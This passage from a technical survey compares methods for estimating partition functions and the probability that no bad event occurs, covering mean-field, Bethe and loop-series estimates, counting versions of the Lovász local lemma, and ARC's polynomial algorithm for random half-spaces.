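Jain, Koehler and Risteski (2018), in *Mean-field approximation, convex hierarchies, and the optimality of correlation rounding*, removed the logarithm and reduced the constant to 3. They construct a product distribution from P by fixing the values of t randomly chosen spins and treating the rest as independent. Fixing the spins lowers the entropy by at most about t. On average, the remaining pairs then have squared covariance of order 1/t, because if many pairs were still strongly correlated, fixing a few more spins would reveal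 a lot about the rest. Treating the remaining spins as independent therefore changes the energy by at most about n‖J‖_F/√t. The two errors balance at t = (n‖J‖_F)^(2/3), which gives the bound.

*A transportation approach to the mean-field approximation* (Augeri, 2019) improved the bound to κ·√n·‖J‖_F, where κ is a universal constant. This is smaller than the older bound when ‖J‖_F is well below √n. The 2018 papers describe the older bound as tight up to constants or logarithms, which is consistent with Augeri's bound only if the worst examples have ‖J‖_F of order √n, where both bounds are of order n.

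For a graph of n vertices, each with d neighbours, and couplings of 1/d, Augeri's bound on the error in log Z is of order n/√d. With a million vertices of degree 10,000, the bound is 10,000 in total, or 0.01 per vertex, times the unknown constant. The estimated probability could therefore be too small by a factor of around e^10,000.

At low degree the general bounds give no information. For the sixteen copies of K_{3,3} with B = 1/2, the bound with constant 3 allows an error of about 205, although bounding each edge separately already shows that the error is at most 50. The actual error is about 10, which makes the estimated probability about 26,000 times too small.

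The other extreme is the Curie–Weiss model, a complete graph with coupling β/n between every pair of n spins. *Taming correlations through entropy-efficient measure decompositions with applications to mean-field approximation* (2018) bounds the mean-field error in log Z by 3·log(nβ), so the estimate of Z is within a factor of (nβ)³. At β = 1/2 the true Z exceeds the estimate by about 10 per cent when n is large. Above β = 1 the model has two phases, and the best product distribution describes only one of them, so mean-field again loses a factor of 2.

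These bounds concern the best product distribution, which may be hard to find. Jain, Koehler and Mossel proved that for every δ > 0 it is NP-hard to compute log Z, or its mean-field value, to within (n‖J‖_F)^(1−δ). If P ≠ NP and δ < 1/3, no efficient algorithm can approximate either quantity in the worst case as closely as the two approximate each other. Jain, Koehler and Risteski gave an algorithm that finds log Z to within o(n) in time 2^(o(n)) whenever ‖J‖_F² = o(n). Their argument that this condition is necessary assumes a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it would fail if the claimed refutation of that form is correct.

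Mean-field methods usually search for the best product distribution by iterating m_i = tanh(Σ_j J_ij·m_j). Jain, Koehler and Mossel showed that if the absolute couplings at every spin sum to at most 1−η, each iteration multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most 1−η. For stronger couplings, the outcome depends on the starting point. In the Curie–Weiss model with β > 1, for example, m = 0 solves the equations but isn't the optimum.

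### The Bethe estimate

Belief propagation also accounts for the dependence between neighbours. On a tree, the distribution P factorizes as

P(x) = ∏_v P_v(x_v) · ∏_uv P_uv(x_u, x_v) / (P_u(x_u)·P_v(x_v)),

with one factor for each vertex and one for each edge. Its entropy is therefore

Σ_uv H_uv − Σ_v (deg(v) − 1)·H_v,

where H_v and H_uv are the entropies of a single vertex and of an edge's two ends. The Bethe approximation uses this expression for every graph. It maximizes energy plus entropy over all choices of edge probabilities that agree at shared vertices. On a graph with cycles such probabilities may not belong to any actual distribution, so the variational principle no longer guarantees a lower bound.

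In the hard-core model, the stationary points of this problem satisfy Weitz's tree recursion. Let R_{u→v} be the odds that u is on when the edge to v is removed. Then

R_{u→v} = λ · ∏ 1/(1 + R_{w→u}), with w running over the neighbours of u other than v.

Belief propagation starts from arbitrary odds and applies this equation until the odds stop changing. With q = R/(1+R) for each message, the formula in *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions on Sparse Random Graphs* (2009) for the Bethe estimate becomes

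log Z_B = Σ_v log(1 + λ·∏_u 1/(1+R_{u→v})) − Σ_uv log(1 − q_{u→v}·q_{v→u}).

The first sum has one term per vertex, for adding that vertex to its neighbours' separate branches. This counts every edge twice, and the second sum corrects for that.

In K_{3,3} with fair coins, all messages can be equal, and each vertex has two neighbours besides the one it sends to. The equation becomes R = 1/(1+R)², or

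R(1+R)² = 1,

so R ≈ 0.466 and q ≈ 0.318. Each of the six vertices contributes a factor of 1.3177 and each of the nine edges a factor of 0.8991, so Z_B = 1.3177^6/0.8991^9 ≈ 13.63. The estimated firing probability is 13.63/64 ≈ 0.213.

| Estimate, fair coins | K_{3,3} | K_4 | 16 copies of K_{3,3} | 24 copies of K_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent edge checks | 0.075 | 0.178 | 1.0 × 10^-18 | 1.0 × 10^-18 |
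| Mean-field | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3.6 × 10^-15 | 2.1 × 10^-22 |
| Bethe | 0.213 | 0.357 | 1.8 × 10^-11 | 1.8 × 10^-11 |
| True value | 0.234 | 0.313 | 8.3 × 10^-11 | 7.5 × 10^-13 |
| Tree-reweighted | 0.315 | 0.483 | 9.3 × 10^-9 | 2.6 × 10^-8 |

The Bethe estimate is the most accurate in every column, but its error has no fixed sign. The estimate is about 5 times too small for the copies of K_{3,3} and 24 times too large for the copies of K_4. It gives both graphs the same probability because the message equations depend only on the degree, and the graphs differ only in their cycles. Belief propagation converges to a single solution on both, so the error can't be detected from its output.

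The last row gives the tree-reweighted estimate, which averages the entropy formulas of many spanning trees. Each tree's formula gives at least the true entropy, because it leaves out any dependence not carried by the tree's edges, so the average gives an upper bound on log Z. In K_{3,3} each edge lies in 5/9 of the spanning trees, so the averaged formula counts each edge's dependence with weight 5/9, where the Bethe formula gives it weight 1. With the mean-field lower bound, this puts the probability for K_{3,3} between 0.125 and 0.315. For sixteen copies the interval spans more than six orders of magnitude, but its width shows how uncertain the estimate is.

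*Adaptive Variational Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Leisenberger and Pernkopf, 2025) treats these edge weights as adjustable. In its experiments on models that mix attractive and repulsive couplings, adapting the weights to the model improved the estimated partition function by several orders of magnitude, but the adapted estimates aren't bounds.

### Several solutions at degree 6

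At degree 6 with fair coins, λ = 1 lies above λ_c ≈ 0.76, and the message equations on a bipartite graph have several solutions. Let messages from the left side have odds R and messages from the right side odds S. In K_{6,6}, the complete bipartite graph with six vertices on each side, the equations are

R = 1/(1+S)^5 and S = 1/(1+R)^5.

One solution has R = S ≈ 0.285. Two more have odds of 0.734 on one side and 0.064 on the other, and they match the two phases that Sly used as switches.

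K_{6,6} has 127 independent sets, so the network fires with probability 127/4096 = 0.0310. The equal solution of belief propagation gives 0.0167, and each unequal solution gives 0.0178. An unequal solution describes only half of the independent sets, so it is natural to add the two unequal estimates, though belief propagation does not do this itself. The sum is 0.0357, which is 15 per cent too high.

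The choice of belief propagation solution hardly affects the estimate on K_{6,6}, but it matters more as the graph grows. On a random bipartite graph of degree 6 with 1,000 vertices on each side, the equal solution's estimate is about 1/80,000 of an unequal solution's. Sly and Sun's limit theorem shows that the unequal solution gives the correct log Z to leading order for such graphs.

Whether the messages converge also depends on the order in which they are updated. If they all start at 0 and change at the same time, they go to 1, then 0.031, then 0.857, and end up alternating between 0.734 and 0.064. This failure to converge is a useful warning, since it can mean that there are several phases. Updating the two sides in turn makes the messages settle on one of the unequal solutions, so the warning is lost.

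Belief propagation's iteration can fail to converge, but other algorithms avoid this problem. *Counting independent sets using the Bethe approximation* gives a message-passing algorithm that reaches a solution on every graph. *The Complexity of Approximating a Bethe Equilibrium* (2011) gives a polynomial-time method for any model with two-valued variables and maximum degree of order log n, though the general problem is thought to be intractable.

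An efficient method for solving the equations is consistent with the hardness theorems, because a solution may give an inaccurate estimate. Above λ_c, Sly and Sun's theorem implies that some of these estimates are wrong by a factor exponential in n, unless NP-hard problems have efficient algorithms. Such errors seem likely on Sly's wired graphs, where each of the m gadgets can settle in either phase. The equations can then have a separate solution for each of the 2^m combinations of phases, and choosing the solution with the highest Bethe value amounts to finding a maximum cut.

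### When the Bethe estimate is a bound

For some models, the Bethe estimate never exceeds the true partition function. *The Bethe Partition Function of Log-supermodular Graphical Models* (Ruozzi, 2012) proves this for attractive models, in which interactions favour equal values at neighbouring variables, and for the hard-core model of independent sets on bipartite graphs. The two cases are related because swapping "on" and "off" on one side of a bipartite graph makes the hard-core model attractive.

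Ruozzi's proof uses graph covers. A k-cover of a graph has k copies of every vertex, and for each original edge, the copies of its two endpoints are matched one to one in any arrangement, so the cover looks locally like the original graph. Vontobel had shown that Z_B is the limit, for large k, of the k-th root of the average partition function over all k-covers. In an attractive model no k-cover has a partition function above Z^k, so Z_B can't exceed Z.

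The argument fails for K_4, which violates its assumption. The cube graph is a 2-cover of K_4 and has 35 independent sets, more than the 25 in two separate copies of K_4. The Bethe estimate of 5.71 exceeds the true value of 5 because many covers replace the triangles of K_4 with longer cycles.

*Belief Propagation, Bethe Approximation and Polynomials* (2017) points out that the belief propagation estimate of Z can be positive even when Z is zero. For example, no assignment of two spin values to the vertices of a triangle makes every pair of neighbours disagree, so Z = 0, but belief propagation with neutral messages gives 2³·(1/2)³ = 1. Dividing by the 8 possible assignments gives an estimated probability of 1/8 for an impossible event.

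In ferromagnets it is also possible to find the best solution quickly. Koehler (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Belief Propagation to Global Optima*, considers models with non-negative couplings J and external fields h that all point the same way. If the mean-field iteration starts with every m_i = 1, then after t rounds its value is within

min{ A/t, 2·(A/t)^(4/3) }

of the mean-field optimum, where A is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of J and h. If belief propagation starts with every message at its most positive value, its value is within

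√(8mn·(1 + J_max)/t)

of the Bethe optimum, where m is the number of edges and J_max the largest coupling.

Koehler calls these bounds dimension-free because in a sparse graph the error per vertex does not depend on the number of vertices. At degree 3 and B = 4, about 2,000 rounds of belief propagation guarantee an error of at most 0.1 per vertex. But for 96 vertices, it takes about 19 million rounds to guarantee a total error of at most 0.1 in log Z_B, which is about 10 per cent in the estimated probability. These are worst-case guarantees, and belief propagation may converge much sooner.

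Without a field, neutral messages always solve the equations, so an iteration that starts from them stays there and misses any better solution. Koehler notes that at low temperature the better solution gives every spin a clear preference for +, although the true average of each spin is zero by symmetry.

For a ferromagnet, the Bethe estimate Z_B is a lower bound on the partition function, is at least as accurate as the mean-field estimate, and takes almost linear time to compute at fixed error per vertex. Jerrum and Sinclair's algorithm is slower but reaches any desired relative error. Belief propagation cannot, because extra rounds only bring it closer to Z_B.

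### Cumulant series

The third estimate expands log Z in powers of the interaction. For a random variable X,

log E[e^X] = κ_1 + κ_2/2! + κ_3/3! + …,

where κ_1 is the mean of X, κ_2 its variance and κ_3 its third central moment. Higher cumulants are more complicated combinations of moments. If X is Gaussian, all cumulants after the second vanish and the first two terms are exact. Truncating the series therefore amounts to assuming that X has a simple distribution.

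By Jensen's inequality, the first term alone is a lower bound on log Z. Mean-field maximizes this bound over distributions in which the variables are independent. The second term adds pairwise dependence that mean-field misses. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, every pair of the n spins has a random Gaussian coupling with mean 0 and variance β²/n. For β < 1/2 the mean-field estimate of log Z is n·ln 2. The variance term adds about β²n/4, which gives the correct leading value. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.4 the correction is 40, so the mean-field estimate of Z is too small by a factor of e^40, or about 2 × 10^17.

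The series applies to the edge-checking network if the checks are softened so that a bad edge passes with probability y = e^(−s). If S is the number of bad edges, all checks pass with probability E[e^(−sS)], so X = −sS. For K_{3,3} with fair coins, the first four cumulants of S are 2.25, 3.94, 7.59 and 12.16. At y = 1/2, the estimates after one to four terms are 0.210, 0.541, 0.355 and 0.399, and the true probability is 0.397. The sixth term still changes the estimate by several per cent.

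E[e^(−sS)] is positive for real s but has zeros elsewhere in the complex plane, where its logarithm is infinite. The power series of its logarithm around s = 0 converges only up to the distance of the nearest zero. For K_{3,3} the nearest zeros are at s ≈ −0.52 ± 0.72i, which is 0.886 from the origin, so the series converges when y is above e^(−0.886) ≈ 0.41 and diverges when y is below it. The original network has y = 0, which corresponds to infinite s, so no truncation of this series can estimate its firing probability. The failure is easy to notice because the first two terms give a "probability" above 1 when y is below 0.32.

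Expanding in the activity λ avoids the infinite s. For K_{3,3},

log Z = log(1 + 6λ + 6λ² + 2λ³) = 6λ − 12λ² + 38λ³ − …

This is the simplest example of a cluster expansion, in which each coefficient is a sum over small connected groups of vertices. For example, the λ² coefficient for K_{3,3} is −12, the sum of −1/2 for each vertex and −1 for each edge. K_{3,3} and K_4 have the same coefficients per vertex up to λ². At λ³, where triangles first contribute, the coefficient per vertex is 6.33 for K_{3,3} and 5.33 for K_4.

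This Z has zeros at λ ≈ −0.206 and −1.40 ± 0.69i, and the first makes the series diverge for λ above 0.206. With fair coins, the first three partial sums are 6, −6 and 32, while the true value is ln 15 ≈ 2.71. Weitz's algorithm still handles degree 3 with fair coins easily. The zero that causes the divergence is at a negative activity, which has no probabilistic meaning, and it doesn't make the problem hard.

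Barvinok's interpolation method avoids such zeros with a change of variable. It replaces λ with a polynomial in a new variable z, chosen so that the polynomial maps a disc slightly larger than the unit disc into a thin strip around the segment from 0 to the target activity. If the strip contains no zeros, the series for log Z in powers of z converges at the target, and its first O(log(n/ε)) terms approximate log Z to within ε.

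In physics, a phase transition corresponds to zeros of the partition function that approach the positive axis as the graph grows. For the ferromagnetic Ising model, Lee and Yang proved that all zeros in the weight z of a + spin lie on the circle |z| = 1. For example, a single edge has partition function Bz² + 2z + B, and at B = 4 its zeros are −0.25 ± 0.97i. Because all zeros lie on the circle, they can approach the positive axis on larger graphs only at z = 1, where there is no external field. Jerrum and Sinclair's algorithm also works at z = 1, so zeros near the target can make a series fail without making estimation hard.

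Above λ_c on bipartite graphs, a series around the empty set fails, but a separate series around each phase can still converge, as the sum over stray vertices does at large activity. Other methods work at smaller activities, down to λ = 1, where all independent sets have equal weight. *Approximately counting independent sets in bipartite graphs via graph containers* (Jenssen, Perkins and Potukuchi, 2021) gives a deterministic approximation scheme for the number of independent sets in d-regular bipartite graphs, for constant d. The graph must expand at a rate of order log²d/d, a weak requirement when d is large. The container method groups independent sets by approximate outlines, which are far fewer than the sets themselves.

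### Sampling the loop corrections

On a graph with cycles, the exact partition function equals the Bethe estimate times a correction for the cycles. For the Ising model without a field, neutral messages give Z_B = 2^n·((B+1)/2)^m. This is the factor in front of Jerrum and Sinclair's sum over even edge subsets A, Σ t^|A|, so that sum is the correction. Chertkov and Chernyak found a similar loop series for general models. Practical estimates truncate this series and are least accurate near a phase transition, where long cycles contribute most.

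*Stochastic Loop Corrections to Belief Propagation for Tensor Network Contraction* (Sim, Park and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole sum by random sampling instead. Its Markov chain moves between even subsets by adding or removing the edges of a cycle, such as one square of a lattice. The empty subset has weight 1, so in the long run the chain spends a fraction 1/Σ t^|A| of its time there, and the inverse of the measured fraction estimates the correction factor. On small square lattices the results agreed with exact enumeration, and on larger ones they were much closer to Onsager's exact solution than belief propagation was.

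The method turns the correction into another rare-event problem. For a square lattice of 32 by 32 spins at its transition, B = 1 + √2, the sum exceeds 10^21, so an unbiased chain would visit the empty subset less than once in 10^21 steps. The method therefore penalizes large subsets to make the empty one more common, and multiplies the result by an average that removes the effect of the penalty. A stronger penalty makes this average fluctuate more. Sim and colleagues call the estimates unbiased at any coupling strength, but the number of samples needed for a given precision can grow with the lattice size and coupling strength.

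The method also applies only to models with two-valued variables, symmetric interactions and no external field, which excludes the hard-core model. The couplings must be attractive, so that no subset has negative weight.

The reported gains over belief propagation are partly due to how it was initialized. Sim and colleagues start with neutral messages, which lead to the neutral solution at every temperature. On the square lattice at B = 8, this solution gives log Z ≈ 3.701 per spin, compared with a true value of about 4.159. Starting from the most positive messages, as Koehler recommends, gives the true value to about five decimal places. On a large lattice, most of the remaining error comes from leaving out the second phase, which doubles Z.

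## The probability that no bad event occurs: CNF formulas and half-spaces

In the edge-checking network, each hidden unit tests two inputs, and the network fires if every test passes. The same design works for tests that read more inputs. A k-CNF formula generalizes the formulas of 3-SAT. Each clause joins k literals (variables or negated variables) with "or", and a solution makes at least one literal true in every clause. The matching network has one hidden unit per clause,

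ReLU(F − k + 1),

where F is the number of false literals in the clause. The unit gives 1 if all k literals are false, in which case the clause fails, and 0 otherwise. With the same output unit as before, the network fires exactly on the solutions. If the inputs are n fair coins, each clause fails with probability p = 2^-k, and

P(no clause fails) = (number of solutions)/2^n.

The hard-core model with fair coins is the case k = 2 in which every literal is negated. Unlike the hard-core model, a general formula may have no solution.

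### The Lovász local lemma

Let D be the largest number of other clauses that share a variable with any one clause. Erdős and Lovász proved in 1975 that a solution exists whenever

e·p·(D+1) ≤ 1.

The proof shows by induction that a clause fails with probability at most 1/(D+1), given that any set of other clauses hold. Split those others into the clause's neighbours, of which there are at most D, and the rest. The rest share no variable with the clause, so given that they hold, it still fails with probability p. Requiring the neighbours to hold as well divides this by the probability that they do, at most. By the induction hypothesis, that probability is at least (1 − 1/(D+1))^D, which is at least 1/e. The conditional probability is therefore at most ep, which is at most 1/(D+1). Multiplying over all m clauses gives

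P(no clause fails) ≥ (1 − 1/(D+1))^m > 0.

The condition is nearly the best possible. The 2^k possible clauses on a fixed set of k variables cannot all be satisfied at once, and they have D + 1 = 2^k, which is only e times the lemma's limit. If each variable appears in at most d clauses, then D ≤ k(d−1), so the lemma applies for d up to about 2^k/(ek).

The lemma's original proof gives no practical way to find a solution. In 2010 Moser and Tardos showed that a simple procedure works under the same condition: draw all the variables at random, then, while any clause fails, redraw the variables in one failing clause. But the solution it finds is generally not uniformly random. Suppose the clauses are "x or y" and "y or z", and the procedure always repairs the first one that fails. Four of the five solutions have y true, so a uniformly random solution would have y true with probability 4/5. The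 procedure ends with y true with probability 7/9. It therefore can't replace the samplers whose typical configurations were used to estimate counts in the hard-core model.

### From finding a solution to counting them

Ankur Moitra's *Approximate Counting, the Lovasz Local Lemma and Inference in Graphical Models* (2016; journal version 2019) gave the first counting algorithm under a condition of this type. The chain rule was an obstacle because it fixes variables one at a time, which can destroy the condition in a formula. If the first k−1 literals of a clause are all false, the clause fails with probability 1/2 instead of 2^-k, and it may have as many neighbours as before. Weitz could use the chain rule because fixing a vertex to be off never raises the maximum degree.

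Moitra marks some of the variables so that every clause has enough unmarked variables to remain unlikely to fail, whatever values the marked variables take. To estimate how often a variable is true, he compares two random solutions, one with the variable true and one with it false, and reveals their marked variables so that they agree wherever possible. The disagreements usually stay in a small region, and a linear program of manageable size recovers the probability from that region. In *Fast sampling and counting k-SAT solutions in the local lemma regime* (2019), Feng, Guo, Yin and Zhang run a Markov chain on the marked variables alone and fill in the others at the end. This avoids a weakness of Glauber dynamics, which changes one variable at a time and may be unable to get from one solution to another.

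These methods worked only for D well below the lemma's limit. They require p·D^c ≤ constant, apart from factors that depend on k and on the number of values a variable can take, so for k-CNF formulas D can grow like 2^(k/c). *Deterministic counting Lovász local lemma beyond linear programming* (He, Wang and Yin, 2022) reached c = 5 for general constraints with a deterministic algorithm that doesn't use linear programming. Wang and Yin then reduced c to about 4.82 for k-CNF formulas.

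In August 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Counting and Sampling Lovász Local Lemma*, reached c = 2 for constraints of any form. Their condition is

4e·p·(D+1)² ≤ 1,

which for k-CNF formulas means D + 1 ≤ 2^(k/2)/(2√e), about 0.30 · 2^(k/2). For clauses of 20 literals, D may be as large as 309. Wang and Yin's condition, with its constants, allows only D = 1.

Liu and colleagues add clauses instead of fixing variables. Let r_i be the probability that clause i fails given that clauses 1 to i−1 hold. Then

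P(no clause fails) = ∏ (1 − r_i).

Every intermediate formula is the original with some clauses deleted, so it still satisfies the condition. For example, let A, B and C be the clauses "x1 or x2 or x3", "x3 or x4 or x5" and "x5 or x6 or x7". If we add them in the order B, C, A, the values of r_i are 1/8, 3/28 and 11/100, and the product is 7/8 · 25/28 · 89/100 = 89/128. So 89 of the 128 assignments satisfy the formula. Treating the clauses as independent would give 128 · (7/8)³, or about 86 solutions.

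To calculate r for A, we need the probability that A fails while B and C hold. This equals

P(A fails, B holds) − P(A and C fail, B holds) = 12/128 − 1/128.

Dividing by P(B and C hold) = 25/32 gives 11/100. For larger formulas, Liu and colleagues write the same kind of probability as an alternating sum over groups of failing clauses called 2-trees. No two clauses in a 2-tree share a variable, so all t clauses in it fail together with probability p^t. But the clauses link up at distance two, as A and C do through B. Each link therefore has up to D² possible ends, and at most (eD²)^(t−1) 2-trees of size t contain a given clause. Together they contribute at most about

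p·(e·p·D²)^(t−1).

Under the condition, e·p·D² is at most 1/4, so the contributions shrink quickly as t grows, even after correcting for the clauses that must hold. The sum can therefore be cut off at a size of order ln(n/ε) and still be accurate enough. The square in the condition comes from these links, whereas the local lemma only involves a clause's direct neighbours.

The deterministic version of the algorithm runs in polynomial time only for fixed k and D. Its exponent is of order kD, which is about 6,000 for k = 20 and D = 309. A randomized version takes time proportional to (n/ε)², up to logarithmic factors and a polynomial in k and D. Liu and colleagues also give a sampler that draws solutions exactly uniformly, in near-linear expected time for fixed k and D. They report that ChatGPT suggested an early estimator that needed stronger conditions and helped develop the sampler.

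Two other preprints obtained approximate samplers independently. The sampler in *A sampling Lovász Local Lemma* (Achlioptas, 2026) starts with no clauses and a random assignment, then inserts the clauses one by one. After each insertion, a random walk changes variables near the new clause. The walk may pass through assignments that violate older clauses, and it doesn't always stop at the first solution it reaches, because that would favour some solutions over others. *A general counting and sampling Lovász local lemma* (Jain, Mizgerd and Pham, 2026) gives each clause its own condition, so a clause can have many neighbours if those neighbours rarely fail. The running time is polynomial, with an exponent that doesn't depend on k or D.

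The independent product can also be accurate in this range. Suppose 10^8 variables each appear in exactly 16 clauses of 20 literals, and no two clauses share more than one variable. The formula then has 8 × 10^7 clauses, and independence gives a firing probability of about 7 × 10^-34. Let p be the probability that a single clause fails. Two clauses that share a variable both fail with probability 2p² if the variable has the same sign in both, and they cannot both fail if the signs differ. Under independence the probability would be p². There are 1.2 × 10^10 such pairs, so they change ln P by at most about 0.011, which is an error of about 1 per cent in the estimate. The error grows with the number of clauses and can be much larger if clauses overlap in many variables.

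### Where counting becomes NP-hard

The hardness result for formulas comes from the hard-core model. Let k be even, and replace every vertex of a graph with a block of k/2 fair coins. Count the vertex as on if all the coins in its block are on, which happens with odds of 1 to 2^(k/2) − 1. The activity is therefore

λ = 1/(2^(k/2) − 1).

Each edge becomes a clause of k negated literals, and the clause fails if all the coins in both blocks are on. A variable appears in as many clauses as its vertex has edges. Since λ_c(Δ) is close to e/Δ for large Δ, this activity exceeds the threshold when Δ is above about e·2^(k/2). Following 2019 work by Bezáková and colleagues, Liu and colleagues confirm that approximate counting is NP-hard when variables may appear in ⌊e·2^(k/2)⌋ + 1 clauses, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

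The table gives the limits on d, the number of clauses a variable may appear in.

| Literals per clause | Efficient counting up to d = | Counting NP-hard from d = | Solution easy to find up to d = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 2,784 | 19,288 |
| 30 | 332 | 89,073 | about 13 million |
| 40 | 7,950 | about 2.9 million | about 10 billion |

When each clause has 20 literals and d is between 2,784 and 19,288, Moser and Tardos's procedure quickly finds a solution of any such formula. However, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can estimate the number of solutions of every such formula. Finding a solution to the hard instances is trivial, because switching every coin off satisfies every clause.

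The tractable and hard limits both grow like 2^(k/2), so the factor 1/2 in the exponent is settled. The limits still differ by a factor of about 9k in d. Measured by D, they differ by a constant factor of about 18, because in the hard instances a clause has only about 2d neighbours. Nobody knows whether there is a sharp threshold between the two limits, like λ_c in the hard-core model. Liu and colleagues list the right constant as an open problem.

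### Barvinok's condition for general events

The results of Liu and colleagues assume that each variable takes finitely many values, all equally likely. Barvinok allows inputs with any distribution, including continuous ones, and any events A_1, …, A_n that depend on them. Suppose A_i depends on r_i of the inputs and shares inputs with Δ_i other events. Let Δ be the largest Δ_i, or 5 if that is larger, and let μ_i be the smaller of r_i and Δ_i + 1. If

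P(A_i) < (3Δ)^(−3μ_i) for every i,

then the probability that none of the events occurs is determined, up to relative error ε, by the probabilities that groups of them occur together. Groups of up to K = e^(O(Δ))·ln(n/ε) events are enough.

Barvinok's proof uses the polynomial

p(z) = E[∏ (1 − z·[A_i])],

where [A_i] is 1 if A_i occurs and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 at z = 0, and at z = 1 it is the probability we want. For z in between, it is the probability that all tests pass if a failed test is excused with probability 1 − z, the softened version used for the cumulant series. The coefficient of z^j is (−1)^j·σ_j, where σ_j is the sum, over all groups of j events, of the probability that the whole group occurs. Barvinok proves that p(z) has no zeros within 1/(6Δ) of the segment from 0 to 1, so his interpolation method recovers ln p(1) from the first K coefficients.

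For the three clauses A, B and C, σ_1 = 3/8, σ_2 = 5/64 and σ_3 = 1/128. The logarithm's series begins

−σ_1 + (σ_2 − σ_1²/2) + (σ_1·σ_2 − σ_3 − σ_1³/3) + …

Its first three terms add up to −0.3633, and the true value of ln(89/128) is −0.3634. In this small case, the series is accurate without a change of variable.

For fixed Δ and r_i, the method takes time n^(O(ln(n/ε))), slightly more than polynomial, because of the number of groups it has to check. Barvinok sketches how counting only connected groups could make the time polynomial in some cases. The method requires a limit on the dependence between events. Linial and Nisan showed that without such a limit, the probabilities of groups of fewer than about √n events do not closely determine the probability of a union.

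The condition is restrictive. If each event depends on two inputs and shares them with at most five other events, each event must have a probability below 15^-6, or about 9 × 10^-8. For k-CNF formulas with D = 5, the condition holds only if the clauses have at least 71 literals, and with clauses that long, Liu and colleagues can handle D up to about 15 billion. Barvinok thinks his bound is unlikely to be optimal, but his theorem is more general. For example, he uses it to count the integer points in a cube that satisfy a system of polynomial inequalities, each involving only a few coordinates.

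### Random half-spaces

These guarantees hold for every instance that satisfies a condition on p and D. If every test reads every input, D is as large as possible and these conditions fail, but one can still seek a good estimate on typical instances. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied such a case to test its matching sampling principle. The problem is to estimate the probability that a random vector x in n dimensions satisfies x·v_t ≥ 0 for every t, where v_1, …, v_k are random unit vectors.

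Each condition restricts x to a half-space, one side of a plane through the origin. As ARC's *Competing with sampling* notes, the probability that x meets all k conditions equals the probability that a one-layer network ReLU(Wx) gives zero at every output. Averaged over the random vectors, this probability is exactly 2^-k.

ARC's algorithm processes the half-spaces one at a time. Let h_t(x) be 1 if x·v_t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with the constant function 1. At step t, it multiplies its current polynomial by h_t and replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, measured by average squared error over x. It returns the average of the final polynomial.

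The calculation is easiest if x is Gaussian, which doesn't change the answer because only the direction of x matters. The natural building blocks are then Hermite polynomials (1, y, y² − 1, y³ − 3y and so on), which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian. Finding the closest low-degree polynomial means dropping the higher terms, and the average is the constant term. With y = x·v_t, a single half-space expands as

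h_t = 1/2 + y/√(2π) − (y³ − 3y)/(6√(2π)) + …

With d = 1, the algorithm stores a number a and a vector b, which stand for the polynomial a + b·x. Each new half-space changes them to

a′ = a/2 + (b·v_t)/√(2π),
b′ = b/2 + a·v_t/√(2π).

After two half-spaces, the estimate is 1/4 + (v_1·v_2)/(2π). The exact probability is 1/4 + arcsin(v_1·v_2)/(2π), so for v_1·v_2 = 0.1 the error is only about 0.00003. After k half-spaces, the estimate begins

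2^-k · (1 + (2/π)·Σ v_i·v_j + …),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the estimate from independence, and the sum corrects it for half-spaces that happen to point in similar directions.

ARC chooses d as the largest whole number with n^d ≤ 1/ε², the number of random draws the algorithm has to compete with. The polynomial then has at most about as many coefficients as there are draws. A later update, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, explains why the terms beyond degree d matter so little. The final answer is the average of the product so far times the product of the remaining half-spaces. Because the remaining half-spaces are random and have no preferred direction, a dropped term of degree d+1 overlaps with their product only by chance. Polynomials of that degree form a space of dimension about n^(d+1), up to a constant, so the squared overlap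 is of order 1/n^(d+1), which is below ε² by the choice of d.

ARC claims that its algorithm runs in time O(k·(log 1/ε)²/ε²), compared with kn/ε² for sampling, so it would be slower only if 1/ε exceeds about 2^√n. Finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression would take time of order 1/ε⁴, which the algorithm avoids by using Hermite polynomials. ARC also claims that the algorithm's expected squared error, averaged over the random vectors, is lower than that of sampling.

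This criterion concerns additive error, so it is easy to meet for rare outputs. With 30 half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions, the probability is about 10^-9. Always answering zero then gives a smaller expected squared error than sampling with fewer than roughly 900 million draws.

ARC's algorithm does better than the criterion requires in this example. With a budget of 1,000 draws, sampling would almost certainly return zero, and the rule gives d = 1. The independent estimate 2^-30 is typically off by about 40 per cent because the sum over pairs fluctuates by that much. The largest terms omitted from the degree-one calculation suggest that its typical error is about 10 per cent. The omitted terms grow with k/√n, so the relative error stays small only while k is well below √n.

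### Random formulas and unsolved cases

The same procedure estimates how many solutions a random formula has. For a clause of three literals, let y_1, y_2 and y_3 be +1 for a true literal and −1 for a false one. The clause then equals

7/8 + (y_1 + y_2 + y_3 − y_1·y_2 − y_1·y_3 − y_2·y_3 + y_1·y_2·y_3)/8,

which is 0 if all three are −1 and 1 otherwise. Products of distinct variables take the place of the Hermite polynomials. For clauses A and B, the constant terms alone give 49/64, and keeping the terms of degree one adds 1/64 for their common variable, which gives the exact answer. ARC claims to match sampling up to logarithmic factors for random formulas with three literals per clause. It also describes a second algorithm, based on simulated random walks, that allows more structure. The sizes of the coefficients in each factor can be arbitrary, as long as their signs are random.

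The claims do not conflict with the NP-hardness theorems, since they concern an average over random formulas and additive error. Some algorithms also achieve small relative error on random formulas. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 algorithm that counts the solutions of typical random k-CNF formulas up to a density within a factor polynomial in k of the point where solutions cease to exist. That point is about 2^k·ln 2 clauses per variable, so for large k the algorithm handles formulas in which a typical variable appears in far more than e·2^(k/2) clauses, the number at which worst-case counting becomes NP-hard.

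ARC has not published a paper on these algorithms, but the update links to internal notes with the details and says a paper may take some time. The method also requires the vectors to be equally likely to point in any direction. Vectors that share a component can change the answer enormously. Suppose v_i = (u + w_i)/√2, where u and all the w_i are perpendicular unit vectors. Then x passes every test exactly when −u·x is the smallest of the k+1 independent numbers −u·x, w_1·x, …, w_k·x, which has probability 1/(k+1). For 30 half-spaces this is 1/31, about 35 million times the estimate that treats the tests as independent.

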